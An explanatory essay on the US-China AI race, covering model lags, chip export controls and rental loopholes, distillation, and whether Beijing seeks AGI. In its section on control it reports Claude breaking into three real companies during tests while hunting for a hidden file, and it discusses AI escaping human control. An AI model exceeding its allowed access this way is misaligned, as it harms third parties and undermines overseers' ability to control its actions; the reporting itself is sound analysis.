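# Whether a US-China AI race can be slowed, and whether China's government would keep control of its AI

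## What is meant by a US-China AI race, and what would stopping it mean?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says the two countries are the only major players, and that Europe has one decent model but is "not in the running". Politicians and executives commonly call the competition a race, and anyone in either country who proposes slowing down hears the same objection, that the other side would carry on. How strong that objection is depends on what the two countries are racing for and what slowing down would involve.

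### The companies and what they build

Five companies lead on the American side. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company that answers to a non-profit foundation, and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also private. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 with a mission of AI safety, and Google and Amazon hold minority stakes. The listed company Alphabet owns Google, which makes Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes Grok, through his rocket company SpaceX.

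The Chinese developers are more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Its investors include Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes its own Qwen models. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has state-backed funds among its shareholders and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, and Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and cars, fund their models from their other businesses. The Chinese state owns none of the six outright, so its power over them is open to dispute.

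All of these companies make their models in roughly the same way. A model is a neural network, essentially a huge table of numbers (the parameters, or weights) used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. The developer feeds the network text, the network predicts the next fragment, and a program adjusts every number slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned a great deal about language and the world. Developers then set it tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and reinforce whatever behaviour succeeds. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

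Each of these steps uses compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and so does running the finished model for its users. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that for at least a decade, developers have been able to improve performance steadily by using more data and computing power. That makes chips the obvious thing to compete over. In May 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, played down DeepSeek but added that it might become a closer competitor with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". The analyst Paul Triolo reports the remark in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review against American chip policy.

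There are two ways to get a strong model without paying the full cost of making one. The easier way is to download a model with "open weights", meaning that its developer has published its parameters for anyone to run and modify. In *China has subverted the AI race*, Cain (2026) gives an example from that summer. After OpenAI's programs broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, Hugging Face's security staff asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused because they had been trained not to assist with intrusions, so the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, which matters for any plan to stop the race.

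The other way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dan Wang, who writes on China at the Hoover Institution, says in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that distillation has helped Chinese engineers keep from falling far behind the American labs.

Developers also hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now. The word gained a second meaning in September 2026, when President Donald Trump told the United Nations that AI ought to be called superintelligence because "artificial makes intelligence fake" (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*). His officials have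 adopted the usage. When he told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", he meant AI in general.

### Four contests under one name

News reports about who is ahead usually compare the two countries' most capable models. The common measure is lag, which is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Wang gives the American labs an "undisputed lead" of six to nine months. Lag is easy to confuse with catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The two can differ because a follower that learns from the leader's models depends partly on the leader for its progress.

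A country can trail in that contest and still get more out of AI by using it widely in its economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus are pushing Chinese developers to compete in areas like this. Many observers think China is winning at putting AI to use. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that it was many steps ahead. An article in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* summarises in Russian, disputes this. American firms use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek lacked the information systems to supply it with data. Many of them, especially in the countryside, still keep patient records on paper.

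Military use of AI is a separate contest. Rendall and colleagues worry that automated warfare could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, though they note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. There is also disagreement about how far the leading companies take part. Triolo maintains that China's most advanced developers are all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, while American officials have justified their chip controls largely by military uses.

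The last sense of "race" is the contest to build the first superintelligence. It rests on the idea that AI systems could take over AI research, with each generation building a better one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Whoever built superintelligence first might gain an advantage over every rival that nobody could later undo. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage.

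Only this last contest has an obvious finish line, but Furman thinks there is no finish line. He compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 miles an hour to 500. The extra speed matters to racing drivers, as better models will matter for cybersecurity and some research, but everyone else gets by at a hundred. If he is right, a few months' lead is only modestly useful. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the same lead could be worth almost any sacrifice. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about which of these views is right.

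### Where the American framing comes from

Triolo traces it to two groups. People working on AI safety developed the idea of "compute governance", which means controlling AI by restricting hardware. Washington's foreign-policy circles were drawn to "choke point technologies", which a rival needs but cannot make. By his account, a general worry about anyone misusing AI narrowed around 2021 and 2022 to a worry about China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips. He also notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of the controls, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo is a critic of the policy, and his history reflects that, but the dates are not in doubt.

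The most explicit official endorsement of a race for AGI in particular came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" priority rating from the defense secretary for the goods the effort would need. All twelve members voted for the report.

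The commissioners' definition of AGI was unusually demanding. It covered systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck". That judgement was about critical technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to the next, and did not establish that China had an AGI programme.

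Two months later DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to its American rivals on what looked like a fraction of the compute. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took up the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries interpreted R1, and they think the race is partly a product of talking about it. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the export rules. A congressional committee took this as evidence that the controls leaked and more were needed, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as proof that the controls had failed. Each reading justified policies that the other side could then cite as evidence of a race. This explains well how the race framing sustains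 itself, but it does not show that the race is only talk, since the companies plainly do compete and some are plainly ahead.

Trump has adopted the race framing. He told CNBC that "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that America was "substantially number one", as reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September, a day after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help to deal with the risks. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further that month, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to *Bessent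 Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

This fits the contest for superintelligence, where the first to arrive might take everything, but makes little sense as a description of Furman's fast cars. Yet the lead Trump cites is in today's models. President Xi Jinping, by contrast, said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) discusses his speech alongside Trump's. Beijing's actions need to be considered separately from what Xi says at conferences.

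### Four meanings of slowing down

**One country slows alone.** Amodei wanted the industry to slow so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed him. Deliberately advancing more slowly than is technically possible is called pacing. If American companies did this and Chinese companies did not, the United States would give up some of its lead. Some people see this as the purpose of having a lead. Rendall and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 for racing ahead partly so that America could "cash in" some of its advantage on safety work later.

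**Both countries could slow down by agreement.** Each government would then need verification, a way to check that the other was keeping its word, and each would fear a breakout, a secret return to full speed. Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but that channel does not by itself slow AI development.

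**One country slows the other.** This is the purpose of export controls, and it is the only one of the four that either government has tried on a large scale. Unlike the other three, it leaves the leader free to go as fast as before. A minister who supports chip controls and a scientist who wants a pause may both talk about slowing AI, but they want nearly opposite things.

**Both countries halt below a set capability.** Rendall and colleagues list several proposals to restrict superintelligence or place a worldwide moratorium on frontier development. A halt needs an agreed capability limit and a way to tell when a model is near it. It also has to last, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

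### Two senses of control

An agreement between governments is useful only if they can carry it out. That takes two kinds of control, and people often assume that a government with the first also has the second.

Control of developers is the state's power over the firms and people that build AI. Washington has some of this power. Cain reports that an American export-control order suspended access until 1 July 2026 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had briefly been the most capable model in the world. Beijing is usually thought to have more control over its developers. Wang says prominent technology entrepreneurs have been cowed since 2020, when regulators targeted Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

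Control of the system means that those in charge can direct, correct and shut down the AI itself. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 tests of its models and, Cain writes, found three occasions when Claude had broken into a real company. Two of the three companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Claude was looking for a file that its testers had hidden as an exercise, and the testers had wrongly told it that it had no connection to the internet. Nobody had permanently lost control, and Cain says the machines did not rebel. But the break-ins would have happened even if a government had been on the telephone with every Anthropic executive that day. In a true loss of control, which would be worse, an AI would act against its controllers and they could not stop or correct it.

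Three claims about the race now compete, and they cannot all be safe to act on.

The first view is Trump's, that America is "substantially number one" and whoever is number one wins. On this view, America has practically won already and could lose only by regulating itself.

The second concerns what China could do if its government set up a programme in which it chose the goal, allocated the compute and directed the laboratories. The Commission described a "centralized top-down approach" under Xi, with few avenues left for dissent. Wang calls China an "engineering state" that can concentrate its resources on monumental tasks. People who apply this view to AI expect the government to keep control of such a programme, usually including the AI itself as well as the laboratories.

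The third claim is that a sufficiently powerful system might obey neither government. Rendall and colleagues write that the winning state could put itself at the top of the international order, but that if the superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

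## Is American leadership in AI already settled?

The United States leads in AI, but its lead isn't settled, because nobody has yet shown that China can no longer catch up. On most measures the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, and Chinese companies have far less computing power. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially" in AI, in a clip that Brookings played on its podcast. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the smallest on record.

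### How far behind are Chinese models?

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the best American score was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145.3 in April, so the lag that December was about eight months. These scores are rough, though. Epoch's margin of error puts Qwen3-Max between 139.8 and 153.2, so it could have been anywhere from a year behind to nearly level.

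The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and also put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). Its method, borrowed from school exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two, p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

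DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind, and the choice of tests explains the difference from CAISI's estimate. On public maths and science tests, the two countries' models are almost level. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it had the results. However, CAISI is part of the US government, so it may not be neutral.

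Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has less at stake, tested how well two Chinese models could hack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on both. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that the Chinese models might not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

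That warning looks sensible so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek comparison, describes it as practically equal to Anthropic's best model. But The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

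AISI and Barry compare open-weight models with closed ones. Their results bear on the US and China only because the open models in question were Chinese and the closed leaders were American. Epoch AI also publishes a general gap between open and closed models, regardless of the developer's nationality, which has averaged four months since January 2026. This is not a China-US gap, since China has closed models too, including Qwen3-Max.

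The most recent numbers are the hardest to reconcile. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, finds a much smaller gap using another of the firm's indexes. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method in Japanese. For each new open model, he looks up when a closed model first matched it, always using the first version of the index so that the scores are comparable. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

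A lag measured on the day of release shows the follower at its best. By 3 December, Fable 5.1 was 93 days old and Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2, so the lag was already about three months. The lag is also measured with a fixed set of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all models this way, since every test belongs to a particular era. Old tests become so easy that they no longer separate the best models, which would make a follower look closer than it is.

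Percentages are an even worse measure of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the distance between top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the remaining gap as 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. The percentage difference between these ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Ordinary users can therefore probably barely tell the models apart, but their votes are poor evidence that the models are equally good at hacking or AI research.

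### Chips and money

The two countries differ far more in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from a non-profit that gives career advice, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and produces about 50 times as much. The first ratio is smaller because China uses so many American chips. Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale of these machines to China since 2019. Chinese firms also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year.

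American companies also spend far more on AI. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their four main Chinese counterparts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

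Exame (2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) That means growth of about 40% a year, much slower than the 177% growth in the year to June. The plan budgets 3.8 trillion yuan, or about $534 billion, for data centres and networks over five years, which is less than the five American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. If American capacity keeps growing at anything like its present rate, China could hit the target and still fall further behind.

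China's more ambitious goal is to make more of the chips themselves. According to Exame, which cites Nikkei Asia, China wants to raise its output of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, from under 20,000 to 100,000 within two years and to 500,000 by 2030. Success would weaken America's main advantage, but so far this is only a plan.

### The chip controls and the ways round them

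Despite export controls since October 2022, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers, although Exame says it authorised DeepSeek to buy some. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year because these cards, which are mostly for gaming and design, fall just below the legal limits.

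Others resort to smuggling. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

But the largest channel is renting chips that other companies own. American law stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly stop those companies from using them in other companies' data centers. Tencent, the Chinese internet group, has a deal to rent chips from the American firm Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model.

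National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this gap in the law arose. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau didn't say whether a chip that stayed in Malaysia and served a Chinese customer was "for" that customer.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to a Chinese-owned company. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule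 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The engineers had about three times that many if their servers in Malaysia held eight such chips each. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exemption for American companies.

The rule has weaknesses. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that decides what people see on shopping and social media sites, and inspectors may struggle to tell what a rented chip is doing. Its legal basis could also be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and that it had lobbied for a new law to give it this power. The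 Bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models. There is some evidence that enforcement works, since Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits. Some of that demand may have moved to rented computing capacity. American policy has also been inconsistent. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" against China but also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

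### How much does distillation help?

Chinese companies have a sixteenth of the compute, so they ought to be further behind than they are. The usual explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and reasoning for millions of questions. The developer can then skip much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model.

Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, but this is Anthropic's own count and doesn't measure how much Alibaba's models improved. Anthropic, which also wants tighter chip controls, says in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 that Chinese laboratories are close to American ones because of export loopholes and "large-scale distillation attacks". Moonshot has faced similar accusations and has also been accused of training on restricted chips in Thailand.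 China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to quantify how much distillation helps Chinese companies. It estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about six and a half. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. The measured lead corresponds to two doublings, or a fourfold advantage, so distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips.

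This is clever, but it may give distillation credit for other things, such as good engineering and tuning models to do well on tests. There is also a rival explanation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 every year as methods improve. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would then be about a year behind at the slower rate and eight months behind at the faster one. If the faster rate is right, distillation has to account for only a month or two. (Some of the efficient models behind the estimate may themselves owe something to distillation, so the two explanations are hard to pull apart.)

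Either way, distillation helps a follower stay close but can't easily take it past the model it copies. It may also produce narrower models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* judges that GLM-5.3's test scores are genuine but that the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

### Is it a dead heat?

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the race is a dead heat. The Arena ratings fit that view, but the compute figures don't. An episode of his podcast is titled *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

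Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Americans keep expecting China to win because they confuse the gap between American and Chinese models with six other things. Three go into building AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial success, open weights and adoption across the economy).

China trains a great many engineers, and some well-known researchers have returned there, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that these are selected examples. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. But we can infer little about today's graduates from people who had already settled in America by 2019, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more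 of China's graduates are staying in China.

China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person. The per-person figure matters little, because data centres aren't limited to a per-person share. Her better reply is that China is short of chips to run on that electricity, though this holds only while the shortage lasts.

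Surveillance does not give China's AI developers the data advantage that people assume. Chinese and American developers train on largely the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, and Chinese companies keep their own platforms closed to one another. Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, will have fallen from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The later stages need specialised data, and China's industry for that data is much less developed than America's.

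Qian objects that the three claims about use have little to do with the frontier, and that people mistake plans and striking examples for the overall situation. The commercial claim is the weakest. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. Open weights have made those models popular abroad, including in America, but that popularity brings in little money for chips. Beijing's adoption figures, which have AI present in 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, are also targets, and the rural hospitals with paper records show that China is far from meeting them.

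Qian argues against people who use China as a reason not to regulate AI, and her replies are strongest over the next year or two. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Could a lead of months become permanent?

The best argument that America's small lead in AI could become decisive starts with AI systems taking over AI research. If they made progress ten times faster, a country that got there six and a half months early would make 65 months' worth of ordinary progress, or more than five years' worth, before its rival started. Its automated researchers would run on chips, so a country with 16 times the compute could run 16 times as many. The leader could also keep its best models to itself, leaving nothing for its rival to distil. It might even use them to sabotage the rival's work, or to build weapons that made competing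 pointless. On this view, today's small lead will soon become enormous, and the compute gap would keep it that way.

Even Anthropic doesn't treat American leadership in AI as settled. Its paper describes two scenarios, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*. In one, the United States tightens its controls, stops distillation and builds a commanding lead. In the other, it fails to act, and Chinese laboratories catch up and may overtake the United States.

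The acceleration hasn't shown up in public test scores either. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Laboratories may have better models that they haven't released, and the steady rise could hide faster progress in the skills that matter for research, but a claim that the explosion has begun needs other evidence. Being first hasn't secured a lasting lead so far. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for much more than three months, although every new leader has been American.

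A lead in AI can shrink in several ways. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold or more every year, a follower can soon build what only the leader could build before. Published research and open weights spread methods to everyone. Spies could steal the parameters of a finished model, which would hand over the whole lead at once, and the incentive to try grows with the model's value. China also has many competing companies, so holding back one would not be enough. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China.

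Making its own chips is a slower way for China to gain compute, so how much it helps depends on when AI takes over AI research. If that happens in 2027, China's wafer targets for 2030 are irrelevant, but by 2035 the United States may no longer have a sixteenfold advantage in compute.

The frontier may also matter less than all this implies. Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop, and El Financiero reports that most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. If most of the value of AI comes from jobs like these, China can do well with models that are six months behind. This is Furman's point about fast cars, and it holds unless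 the best models can do something decisive that cheaper ones can't.

The coming year should help decide between these views. If the Institute for Progress is right, and if Washington enforces the November rule and American companies block distillation, China's lag on tests with unpublished questions should grow from about six months towards 13. If it stays where it is, Chinese developers need American chips and models less than most people think. Even a 13-month lag would not show that the American lead is permanent. To show that, American models would have to start improving much faster than 14 points a year, and Chinese models would have to reach the same level later without a similar acceleration. If Chinese models did accelerate, China would still be some months behind, as it is now.

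## Is the Chinese government trying to reach superintelligence first?

The Chinese government is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first, as far as anyone outside its leadership can tell. It openly wants China to lead the world in AI, and some of the country's best-known developers want to build AGI. But nobody has produced good evidence of a state programme to build superintelligence before the United States does, and most of what the government asks of its officials concerns AI in factories, hospitals and phones. It is much harder to know what the government would do if it came to believe superintelligence was near.

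In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China a global leader in AI by 2030, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A year later Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI was a "strategic question", according to an article this July on the Beijing news site Qianlong. But Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as separate applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, so the 2017 goal is poor evidence that they wanted superintelligence.

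### A phrase with two translations

The argument about AGI depends partly on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean artificial general intelligence or just "general-purpose AI" that handles many tasks. The Politburo first used the phrase in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the party usually clarifies big announcements in its own newspapers. A couple of months later, an article in one of them, People's Daily, explained the phrase as meaning systems that can do several tasks, and said these were at an early stage. This explanation favours translating the phrase as "general-purpose AI".

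The same phrase is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main blueprint for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. In the English version given in Business Standard's *Beyond AI*, China will "explore development paths towards artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

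In a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and meant "general-purpose" AI. Another answered that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents because it usually influences the criteria for promotion. A third pointed out that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

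At least one Chinese specialist, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, doesn't think Beijing has adopted AGI as a goal. Three months after the plan came out, Lu wrote in a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Either Lu prefers the modest translation or overlooked the clause. Lu also thinks American governments have been laying the groundwork for AGI since an Obama administration report in 2016. Some Americans read China's 2017 plan in much the same way.

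Even the ambitious translation describes AGI only as something to explore. Beijing uses stronger language about technological leadership in general. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes Beijing's promise of "extraordinary measures", but this covers quantum technology and other advanced fields as well as AI. Nuclear fusion, 6G and brain-computer interfaces are also priorities.

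Little in Xi's speeches sounds like a race to superintelligence. In his July speech in Shanghai, he called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control", according to the official English version (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He repeated the call for human control when he met Trump on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But a government that was secretly racing would say the same things to foreigners, so Beijing's instructions to its own officials are better evidence.

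### What officials have to deliver

Their main instructions come from AI Plus, an initiative to put AI to use across the economy and government. The AI Plus opinions, issued in 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, name six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, and call for an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. These headline targets measure how widely people use AI, and a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

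Local governments copy the targets. In July 2026 the city of Chongqing published its own five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*. The plan repeats the 90% goal and adds a target for the city's core AI industries to be worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Chongqing's officials could meet both targets without anyone in the city training a frontier model.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026). He writes for Brookings that Chinese companies are instead racing to get more out of each chip, to spread AI through the economy and to build it into machines such as robots. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, also describes wide use as the priority. China has domestic reasons for this, as its population is ageing and shrinking. Beijing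 wants robots to take over work as people retire, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

However, China may be running these races because it lacks the chips for the American one. In August the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) (China Electronics News) argued that competition in AI had moved from the performance of models to whole industries, but conceded that China was short of computing power. China's priorities might change if the shortage ended.

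Beijing has held most companies back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests it is not trying to reach superintelligence first. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would be unlikely to turn down the best chips it could buy. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and wants to stop depending on America.

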